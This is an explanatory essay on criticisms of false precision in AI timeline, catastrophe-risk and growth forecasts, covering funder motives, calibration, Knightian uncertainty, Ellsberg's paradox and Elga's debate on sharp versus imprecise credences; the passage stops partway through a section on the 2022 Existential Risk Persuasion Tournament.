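# False precision in forecasts and growth models of AI: the critique and the replies

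## What is being criticised, and the argument in outline

False precision means stating a quantity more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence allows. The stock example is a museum guard who tells visitors that a skeleton is 65,000,004 years old, because a scientist told him it was 65 million years old when he started the job four years ago. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), critics make this charge against research that puts figures on the future, such as the probability that AI kills a large share of humanity, the year in which machines match human professionals, and the growth rate of the world economy after that. Philanthropic funders worried about AI risk have paid for a good part of this research. Critics say that nobody knows enough to give such figures, and also that the figures misdirect charitable money. These are separate criticisms, though people often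 make them together.

The main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. When it announced the new name, it reported that it had helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give over $4 billion across all causes, and that it had backed AI safety work since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

### Surveys, timeline models and growth models

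Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments collect credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks it is as likely as not to rain tomorrow has a credence of 50% in rain. A survey reports the median credence of its respondents. In a tournament, forecasters also compete, and the organisers score their accuracy if the outcomes are known in time.

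The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a typical result. It surveys a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people whose past tournament forecasts were among the most accurate). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters put the median year at 2047.

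The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century, so anyone who hears only the date will misread the result. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.8 × 0.5, or a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the year with even odds then falls in the late 2050s. This method is rough, because the product of medians is not the median of the products.

A timeline model is a calculation that gives a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some level of ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple one for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses for the model's three inputs were that AI already doubles the speed of engineers at the leading companies (an "uplift" of 2), that the excess of uplift over 1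 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The same arithmetic gives a very different date if the guess for present uplift changes. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as something like a lower bound. With that value the excess starts at 0.04 and needs almost nine doublings, which moves the date to the spring of 2030. The team's published forecasts come from a fuller model with many more inputs, and they also shift considerably. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a more demanding milestone, an AI that makes a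 company's human researchers dispensable, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone even odds of arriving before 2029. Forecasters should revise their credences when evidence comes in, but revisions of this size mean that a median is of little use without the spread around it.

Economists' growth models are sets of equations that derive economic output over time from labour, capital and technology. The modeller fixes some inputs from outside, such as a population projection; others grow inside the model, as when part of each year's output becomes next year's machinery. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked what happens if AI systems can do the work of people. More output then pays for more AI systems, which produce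 more ideas and more output, and in many standard models growth keeps accelerating past 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth". The report also includes a simple curve that fits estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and, extended forward, has output approaching infinity by 2047. Davidson didn't believe that projection, and his own verdict on explosive growth by 2100 was deliberately imprecise: "plausible but far from certain".

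### Why the funder wanted numbers

Davidson's strategic reason for forecasting was that a working estimate of when transformative AI would arrive helped Open Philanthropy divide money between AI risk and its other causes. Open Philanthropy was considering long-range figures early on. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, mentioned an estimate of a 10% chance that a certain kind of advanced AI would exist within 20 years.

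The other reasons concern everyday grantmaking. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reproduces four of them from an internal document. Forecasters who check their predictions may get better at predicting. "Seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%, and a number makes clear which is meant. A written forecast records what the funder expected of a grantee before hindsight can distort the memory. Finally, a funder often can't tell whether its money did any good, but it can find out whether its predictions came true. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting*, a later statement of purpose, publicly justified the practice on grounds of "transparency, accountability, and accuracy". *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick 2024) announced a separate forecasting programme on this basis. Coefficient Giving closed it as a separate fund on 30 March 2026, but is continuing what it considers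 key forecasting grants through other funds.

Checking predictions requires a standard, and the usual one is calibration: the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is cheap, however, because a forecaster can say 50% about every coin-flip question and achieve it. The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the mean squared error of the forecasts,

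BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

By March 2022 Open Philanthropy's staff had scored 743 of their 2,850 predictions. Prieto reported an average Brier score of 0.217 and decent calibration, except that events staff called more than 90% likely happened only a little over half the time, though there were just eight of them. Staff made their predictions in seconds or minutes and mostly scored their own. Only 13% of predictions looked four or more years ahead. The record supports using numbers to manage grants but has almost no bearing on a forecast for 2050.

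### Four complaints under one name

Precision is how narrowly a statement specifies a value, and accuracy is how close that value is to the truth. The forecast "AGI will arrive on 4 March 2031" is extremely precise and almost certainly wrong, while "AGI will arrive some time in the next thousand years" is much more likely to be right but too vague to be useful. The accuracy of probabilities can be judged only over many forecasts. If a panel gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and it never happens, the estimate may still have been sensible. Critics of false precision can object before the outcome is known, because their complaint is that a figure is more precise than the current evidence supports.

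People who use the phrase "false precision" have at least four different faults in mind. The mildest is giving too many digits, which rounding fixes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The headline described the second figure as "roughly 52% higher". The division is correct, but both figures are guesses, too uncertain to support the 2 in 52. The same panel gave a 0.08% chance, under slow progress, of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Giving 0.08% rather than 0.1% implies that forecasters can tell eight chances in ten thousand from ten for an event without precedent.

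Ranges can also be too narrow. Muehlhauser noted that people without training who claim 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. Model-builders worry about this in their own output too. When the AI Futures model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, Brendan Halstead thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Widening the range corrects for overconfidence, but he had to judge by feel how far to go.

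A more serious complaint is that some numbers have no method behind them. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. An insurer can offer a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how often an event happens, such as drivers in the same city. An astronomer estimating the risk of asteroid strikes can offer physics and a long record of small impacts. For human extinction through AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither kind of evidence, and the tournament estimates they cite differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Rounding an estimate or widening it into a range doesn't solve this problem, because "somewhere between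 1% and 20%" needs evidence as much as "7.3%" does.

The last complaint is that a model's output can hide doubt about the model's form. Changing present uplift from 2 to 1.04 in the calculation above addresses parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values that go into a model whose form one accepts. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form itself, such as whether uplift grows exponentially at all, and varying the three inputs will not reveal it. In Davidson's report, for example, a steady exponential fits 150 years of American income per head and implies growth of about 2% a year until 2100, while the curve that fits twelve thousand years of world output goes to infinity.

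Modellers know about this problem and try to allow for it. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the team admitted that until recently its model had left out the time needed to retrain systems with new algorithms, and added, "There might be similar things we haven't thought of yet." Eli Lifland explained in the same update that he had earlier moved his date for a superhuman coder from the model's December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and was glad he had. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected the more demanding research milestone in 2027, so by their own later estimate the allowance had moved his date in the wrong direction.

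### The argument as numbered premises

The critique of AI forecasting as a whole leans mostly on the two heavier complaints, missing methods and doubtful model forms. Its full version runs:

1. The quantities in question, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe or the date of AGI, lie under Knightian uncertainty: no well-grounded probabilities for them are available, as they are for a roulette wheel.
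2. A number for such a quantity therefore conveys more than anybody knows.
3. Funders give more weight to considerations that come with numbers than to those that do not.
4. So money leans toward what people can measure, such as compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems), and away from institutions and politics.

Defenders answer each step of the argument. Against the appeal to Knightian uncertainty, they say that anyone who must act is already betting at some odds, and that parts of the subject can be tested. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a year's forecasts with results. Against the second premise, they say that a credence is meant only to report a belief, and that "probably" reports the same belief less clearly. On funders' habits, they say that grantmakers working on catastrophic risk rely on qualitative judgment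 anyway, and that funding might favour technical work because of a considered view of what matters or what is feasible.

The first two premises can hold while the last two fail. A foundation might commission worthless figures and then ignore them. Coefficient Giving's account of itself comes fairly close to this: where the goal is something like a lower risk of bioterrorism, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants "less illuminating" and relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking. (That is a funder describing its own habits, and its grant records are a better test.)

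Measurability bias, which means giving a factor more weight or money because it is easy to measure and not because it matters more, can also occur without false precision. Laboratories can measure lead in blood accurately, but a funder might still favour work on lead poisoning over work on press freedom only because lead can be given a figure. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, written by someone ranked eighth on a forecasting platform, objects to funding on grounds other than accuracy and describes the whole field as a solution in search of a problem.

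Even supporters of forecasting say that forecasts influence where money goes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, guessed in a comment on Tereick's announcement that no other research had shifted as much altruistic capital in recent years as work on AI timelines. But if the timelines are informative, the money should have shifted. A preference for numbers also doesn't necessarily lead people to neglect politics, because forecasters make numerical predictions about politics too. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A critic who says that a preference for numbers leads people to neglect institutions must also claim that figures about compute are more plentiful or more persuasive than figures about governments.

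Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower objection. They oppose using these probabilities in public policy, on the grounds that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept. They allow that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which include philanthropic foundations.

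## Knightian uncertainty and whether every belief has a probability

Critics call uncertainty about AI "Knightian" after the economist Frank Knight, who was trying to explain profit. Perfect competition should push prices down to costs, yet some firms keep making a profit. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, argued that ordinary risk couldn't be the reason, because a firm that knows how often warehouses burn can pool the losses or insure against them, which makes them one more cost. In his account, only dangers that nobody can measure make profit possible, and he kept the word "uncertainty" for those.

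Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from. The shape of a die is enough to work out the chance of throwing a six. An insurer can't work out the chance that a particular building will burn this year in the same way, but can count the fires among similar buildings. Knight classed both as risk. His example of uncertainty was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer calculates what he can, but in the end he makes an estimate, and for estimates Knight saw "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". The date of AGI looks like an even clearer case of uncertainty than the manufacturer's decision.

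Knight qualified all this heavily. He thought the difference between counting and estimating was one of degree, because nothing is wholly unique and one could, if necessary, count how many factory extensions had succeeded. One could also judge an estimate by its author's record, grouping that person's decisions on all sorts of matters, which is roughly what forecasting tournaments do. He insisted that businessmen do form probabilities in such cases, and often a second probability that the first is right. He also held that for someone facing a single decision on its merits, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. So he supports the critics' view that a date for AGI has no actuarial basis, but he gives no reason why people shouldn't have a number in mind.

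Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the social position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability for any of these, and wrote that "we simply do not know."

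Keynes observed that people have to act even when they can't calculate the probabilities, so they behave as though they had calculated them. They rely on conventions: they treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assume that current prices reflect a correct view of what is coming, and fall back on what everybody else thinks. Opinions formed this way can change suddenly and violently because they have so little basis. The median forecast of an expert panel may be a convention of the same kind if the panellists formed their views by reading one another.

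### Not knowing the odds and not knowing the possibilities

Later writers have used Knight's name loosely. Weisbach (2015), in *Introduction: Legal Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, treats "Knightian uncertainty", "deep uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as names for the same condition. Decision theorists usually use "ambiguity" more narrowly, for cases where a person knows all the possible outcomes but lacks some of the probabilities. "Deep uncertainty" is more common in policy analysis, such as work on climate, where experts also disagree about which model to use and sometimes about what would count as a good result. In the critics' first premise, Knightian uncertainty covers any case without well-grounded probabilities, so it includes both.

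Unawareness means not knowing what the possibilities are. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) found the idea under many names, including "unforeseen contingencies" in economics and "state space uncertainty" in philosophy. Writers on entrepreneurship also call it Knightian uncertainty, though Knight himself mentioned wholly unexpected events almost as an afterthought. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, gives the example of someone two hundred years ago wondering whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. Even if they listed every science they knew of, added all the future ones they could imagine, and spread their credence over the list, they would very likely miss computer science.

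Someone facing an urn of 60 balls, each black or yellow, knows that the number of black ones is between 0 and 60, but nobody can set such limits on possibilities they haven't thought of. This is a problem for Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. In *Uncovering unknown unknowns*, Feduzi and Runde consider classical Bayesian methods ill equipped to handle it. But *Presbyter takes Knight*, an editorial on insurance, examines liability claims that change in unprecedented ways and concludes that the Bayesian framework is adequate except when the problem is the sample space itself, meaning the list of possible outcomes.

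The usual Bayesian fix is to add an entry for "something nobody has thought of" and give it some probability. The total still comes to 100%, but the forecaster can't say much about what happens if that entry comes true. Her question may also turn out to be a bad one. Ngo imagines someone a century ago asking whether humans will be extinct in a thousand years. If everyone by then is digital, or has merged with AI, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer.

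### The argument from betting

Frank Ramsey in 1926, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in 1954 developed the main argument against Knight and Keynes. They held that a probability measures how a person is disposed to choose, so she can have one without any reference class.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the world has AGI by 2050 and nothing otherwise. Ignoring the long wait for the money, most people would buy it for one cent and sell it for 99. A given person has some price in between at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell. If that price is 40 cents, she acts as if her credence were 40%, even if she has never thought about percentages.

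Her prices for different tickets have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she would pay 60 cents for this ticket and 60 cents for the opposite one, which pays $1 if there is no AGI by 2050. A bookmaker who sells her both takes $1.20, pays out $1 whatever happens, and keeps 20 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a person who will buy or sell at her stated prices is safe from Dutch books only if those prices obey the laws of probability.

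Savage replaced the bookmaker with axioms for preferences among actions whose results depend on how the world turns out. He proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she had a single probability for each event and a utility (a number for how much she values it) for each result, and always took the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the results' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

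A Knightian can accept the proof but reject Savage's axiom that, given any two options, a person must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone who takes Keynes's view might say that she neither has a preference nor is indifferent between the AGI ticket and a ticket on a wheel that wins 37% of the time. Economists have models of such incomplete preferences, and Gans uses one by Truman Bewley in *Knightian Uncertainty and Bayesian Entrepreneurship*. The Dutch book argument doesn't rule out her position either. She could refuse to pay more than 10 cents for the AGI ticket or to sell it for less than 80, and decline to trade in between. If she prices the opposite ticket to match, no bookmaker can be sure of a profit from her.

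Defenders of the betting argument reply that people can't always decline to trade. A foundation with money must either give it away or keep it, and either choice is a bet. But a single choice reveals little about the odds behind it. Suppose a funder pays $1 million for work that it values at $20 million if an AI catastrophe is on the way and at nothing otherwise. It acts as if the chance of catastrophe were above 5%, but it would have made the same grant at 6% or 60%. To infer a precise credence, one would need to see the funder choose consistently across many grants with finely graded prices.

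### Ellsberg's urn

Even with simple bets, people often choose in ways that Savage's axioms rule out. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A person draws one ball, and four bets pay as follows.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
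| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Let r, b and y be the probabilities that such a person gives to red, black and yellow. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 means that r > b. Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 means that b + y > r + y, and therefore that b > r, so no probabilities fit both preferences. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain these choices, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who wants the money should take the bet with the better chance of winning it.

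The choices make sense as a dislike of unknown odds. Bet 1 has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, while bet 2's chance could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Bet 4 has exactly a 2/3 chance, while bet 3's could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. In both pairs people pick the bet whose odds they know. This breaks Savage's "sure-thing" principle, which says that an event shouldn't affect a choice if both options pay the same when it happens. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the first two bets and $100 on either of the last two, so the possibility of drawing one shouldn't affect either choice.

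Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, conclude that such choices violate the hypothesis that single probabilities can represent people's uncertain beliefs. Bradley (2015) argues that the choices fit Bayesian theory if a given increase in chance is worth less to people the more chance they already have, much as an extra dollar is worth less to the rich. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*, questions the experiments. In most of them somebody else knows what is in the urn, and it is sensible to avoid betting against people who know more. When Chen removed this difference in knowledge but left the odds unknown, his subjects preferred the ambiguous bet.

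*The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox*, a post on LessWrong, remarked that almost everyone there accepted Savage's conclusion and regarded the common choices as wrong. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* describes a method of choosing that produces them without ever exposing its user to a Dutch book, so people who make these choices are not necessarily exploitable. Knight had considered a similar urn forty years before Ellsberg. He thought that a man who knew only that it held red and black balls would have to bet as though the chances were equal.

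### Imprecise credences and Elga's two bets

Some philosophers say that people who dislike unknown odds are right to have no single probability. They represent a person's belief as a range of probabilities, or more exactly as a set of probability functions, which they call an imprecise credence. For drawing a black ball from Ellsberg's urn, the range would be 0 to 2/3.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) uses an example to introduce the idea that some beliefs call for a range of probabilities. A stranger pulls three things from a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any single probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems arbitrary, and a range like 10% to 80% seems more honest. James Joyce, Isaac Levi and Peter Walley have all defended ranges for such cases. In their view, even someone with unlimited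 computing power and perfect introspection would be wrong to settle on 54% with only those three objects to go on. Mark Kaplan called the opposite view, that rationality requires a single number, "the sin of false precision".

Elga holds that view. He imagines offering someone two bets on a proposition H, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person knows in advance that she will be offered both bets, and she learns nothing about H between them. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5, because she wins $15 on one and loses $10 on the other. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would turn down both.

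People with a single credence p pass this test automatically. The expected gain in dollars is 15 − 25p from A, which is positive when p is below 60%, and 25p − 10 from B, which is positive when p is above 40%. At least one bet is therefore attractive at every p. But if a person's credence runs from 10% to 80%, her expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for A and from −$7.50 to $10 for B. On the natural view, she may accept or decline each bet, which allows her to decline both and give up a certain $5.

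A defender of ranges could tell her to bet by the midpoint, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to her, but evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 45% is also too thin to justify that price. She could instead narrow her range to between 60% and 80% when she turns down A, which would make B look attractive. Elga objects that, by this reasoning, someone should become confident of rain because she has put on a poncho.

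That leaves rules about combinations of choices. *Combining Bets* (2008), a blog post with the same pair of bets, concluded that a person may turn down either bet but not both. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she turns down A and then considers B. In another, she has never been offered A. Her beliefs about H and the amounts she could gain or lose on B are the same in both. Elga concludes that if she may refuse B in one situation, she may refuse it in the other, so a rule against refusing both bets is unjustified.

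Several of Elga's opponents deny that there is a problem. Levi saw this consequence of his own theory years earlier and accepted it. He thought a rational person didn't have to keep the same probability distribution from one choice to the next. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this, and can only ask readers to picture someone throwing away $5. Advocates of "resolute choice" reject his treatment of Sally. They hold that a rational person sometimes follows through on a plan even when she has no separate reason to at the time, because people who keep to plans do better overall. On their view, Sally can decide at the start to take at least one bet, and stick to it.

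In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that Elga hasn't shown that only people with single credences satisfy his principle. Chandler adds that a slightly weaker principle is compatible with at least one theory of imprecise credences, and that Elga gives no good reason for insisting on the stronger one.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that his argument fails against people who choose the option with the best worst case, provided that they think ahead. Suppose the person with a credence of 10% to 80% chooses this way. If she takes A, she will then want B too, because the pair guarantees $5, whereas A alone might be worth −$5. If she turns down A, she will also turn down B, because B alone might be worth −$7.50, and she will end up with nothing. She can foresee this, so she takes A and then B.

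This way of choosing can lead people to pay to avoid relevant information, an odd result that Elga also notes. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of the same two bets, A or B, she gets, and she has to accept or refuse before it lands. The expected value of accepting is half of 15 − 25p plus half of 25p − 10, which is $2.50 whatever p is, so she accepts. If she sees the coin first, she faces A alone or B alone, and refuses either one because of its worst case. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 to avoid seeing the coin before she decides.

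Elga assumes for convenience that every extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor, and notes that he could adjust the bets for people who value money differently. Without that adjustment, even someone with a single credence can reasonably reject each of two bets alone but accept them together. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of AI catastrophe, gives an example in *Knightian uncertainty*. One bet costs $1 million and pays $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and the other has the same terms for tails. He would take both together and gain a dollar, but he would take neither alone, because losing a million would hurt him far more than winning a million would help.

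Even if Elga is entirely right, his argument would do little to support published forecasts. He argues that a perfectly rational person has some single credence, but says this doesn't make any particular credence correct. Two such people could look into the same bag and settle on 18% and 91%. He also allows that theories of imprecise credence may be good guides for people who are less than perfectly rational, as all AI forecasters are.

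### The dispute in writing about AI

Neither philosophers nor the people who argue about AI risk have settled whether every belief has a probability. Grilo (2026) shared Elga's paper and strongly endorsed its conclusion in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk and its funding discuss their ideas.

Soares also defends single credences, though his post is about bets, not AI. He accepts most of the Knightians' practical advice, agreeing that credences are fuzzy, that people should expect surprises, and that it is often wise to widen the error bars or to wait and learn more. But he denies that this requires a second kind of uncertainty with its own rules. He argues against the best-worst-case rule with a puzzle in which a person faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer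 B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average gain $3) | wins $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average gain $5) | wins $10 |

Someone who assumes the worst about the box but accepts the stated odds inside it compares an average of $3 with a certain $2 and opens drawer A. She loses $1,000 ninety-nine times in a hundred. Soares objects that she is paranoid about one arbitrary part of her ignorance and reckless about the rest. He thinks people should express caution through their utilities. If they dread losing $1,000, they should count the loss as very bad, and they will then avoid drawer A without any special rule. This is a good argument against one way of acting on a range of probabilities, but it leaves open whether the person with the toothpaste and the jellyfish had enough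 evidence for a single probability.

Ngo, an AI researcher, was more interested in why arguments about AI risk go wrong. He observes that some people report the probabilities their own picture of the world implies, while others first allow for flaws in their picture that they can't identify. Someone in the second group might be unable to imagine any future in which humans cooperate with aliens, and still give it a 10% or 30% chance because the subject is so hard. Trouble starts when someone in the first group announces a 90% credence that AI will wipe out humanity, and someone in the second replies that nobody can see the future well enough to justify such a figure. Both get annoyed, and neither discusses the reasons for their estimates. Ngo thought this had kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI.

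He advises people in the first group to describe their reasoning instead, for example by saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". A listener can then start arguing about the paths, whether they take the sentence to justify a 10% credence in catastrophe or a 90% one. People in this group who do give a number should explain how much allowance for the unknown it includes.

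The size of that allowance is hard to estimate. Ngo suggests judging it from outside the model, by how long someone has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions they have made, much as Knight proposed judging a man's estimates by his record. The clearest report would then have three parts, such as 30% true, 20% false and 50% unknown. Ngo says that in practice people add the unknown part to whichever side doesn't carry the burden of proof. With these figures, someone who thinks the pessimists must prove their case would report a 30% chance of catastrophe, and someone who thinks the optimists must prove theirs would report 80%, even though the two could disagree only about the burden of proof. Ngo calls this habit unprincipled, and it is part of his reason for advising against credences on such subjects.

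Readers of the post disputed whether the problem was mainly one of communication. One thought that Yudkowsky's critics had understood him and rejected his way of reasoning about AI. Another pointed out that doubting a model doesn't have to make someone more hopeful. He found it hard to predict when and how AGI would arrive, and this made him more pessimistic, because people would struggle to make safe what they couldn't foresee. A third asked Knightians to explain exactly what makes a subject unpredictable. Nobody can predict a pinball game beyond a certain number of bounces, for instance, but that argument identifies a specific limit, and a skilled player can still keep the ball in play.

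### What follows for AI forecasts

If the Knightians are right, a single date for AGI or a single probability of catastrophe is too precise, and forecasters should give ranges or, where the possibilities themselves are unclear, descriptions. A similar complaint applies to ranges, because their ends are numbers too, and it isn't obvious why the toothpaste range should stop at 80% and not 83%. Knightians would also need a way to make decisions with ranges. And if risk and uncertainty differ in degree, as Knight thought, they would have to argue their case separately for each forecast. A prediction about next year's benchmark scores can draw on far more past cases than a prediction about human extinction, for which Narayanan and Kapoor find no reference class at all.

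If the Bayesians are right, everyone who chooses consistently has a credence about AGI, and it makes no sense to say that no probability exists. This doesn't refute the critics' first premise, which is that no *well-grounded* probabilities are available. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage required only that a person's credences be consistent with each other, and consistent credences can still be wrong or based on little evidence.

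A probability may also be unstable. Someone might price a ticket on a fair coin and a ticket on more toothpaste in the bag at 50 cents each. A hundred more tosses would hardly change the first price, but one more object from the bag could change the second a lot. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, which moved by more than a year in three months, seems more like the toothpaste price than the coin price. Single figures would be more informative if forecasters also said how far they expected them to move.

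Finally, a credence can guide the person who holds it without giving other people a reason to share it. A foundation's director who thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe can reasonably spend money on that basis. But if a colleague puts the chance at 1%, her 10% gives him a reason to change his mind only as far as he trusts her judgment. If he doesn't trust it, she will have to show him the evidence behind her estimate.

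## The case against putting a probability on AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between believing a probability estimate and giving other people a reason to believe it. They know of only three ways to persuade a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask people to trust her judgment. They argue that all three fail for human extinction through AI, so a government that restricts people because of such an estimate can't justify the restrictions to them.

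The critics don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to one-off events, so the betting arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage don't refute their case. They also accept that estimates of AI risk could one day have better support.

### Past cases and theories

For almost any event, a forecaster can choose among several reference classes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", uses the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard human extinction caused by AI as much further from any precedent. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears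 on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They consider the difference between this and more ordinary forecasts one of degree. A car insurer's estimate might shift by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, and an insurer can tolerate that.

Even with plentiful data, an estimate of extinction risk may depend on extrapolating far beyond it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the line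 fits death tolls across three powers of ten and would have to hold for another seven. A very slight downward bend could lower the estimate by a factor of 1,000 or more. The slope changed considerably even within the 50 years studied.

A reliable theory can support a precise probability even without past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and the only thing he doesn't know is which one. Astronomers come closest to this in real life. Besides their record of small asteroid impacts, they can use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture.

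Several researchers have tried something similar for AI. They estimated how much computation AGI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the human brain uses, and then making further assumptions about how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than the astronomers'. Even if the assumptions were sound, they could only help estimate when AGI would arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

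Another difficulty, pointed out by a reader of their essay, is that a "10% chance of catastrophe" is ambiguous unless the forecaster says how much effort to prevent it she has assumed. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid, and an estimate of climate risk can assume that everyone carries on as usual. An estimate of AI risk can't leave out human action, because people build the AI and there would be no risk without them. Assuming no safety work doesn't give a sensible baseline either, since companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. The assumed level of effort matters especially to funders, who want to know how far their grants would lower the figure.

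None of this shows that the risk is small. Another reader used the essay's example of an alien landing against it. If people learned from a reliable source only that aliens would arrive in 20 years, they would have no reference class or theory of alien behaviour, but it would still be sensible to prepare.

### The estimates from the 2022 tournament

Forecasters have nothing to count and no theory to apply, so they have to rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor test this judgment on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people forecast dozens of questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers from June to October 2022. They went through four stages of deliberation and were rewarded both for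 accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

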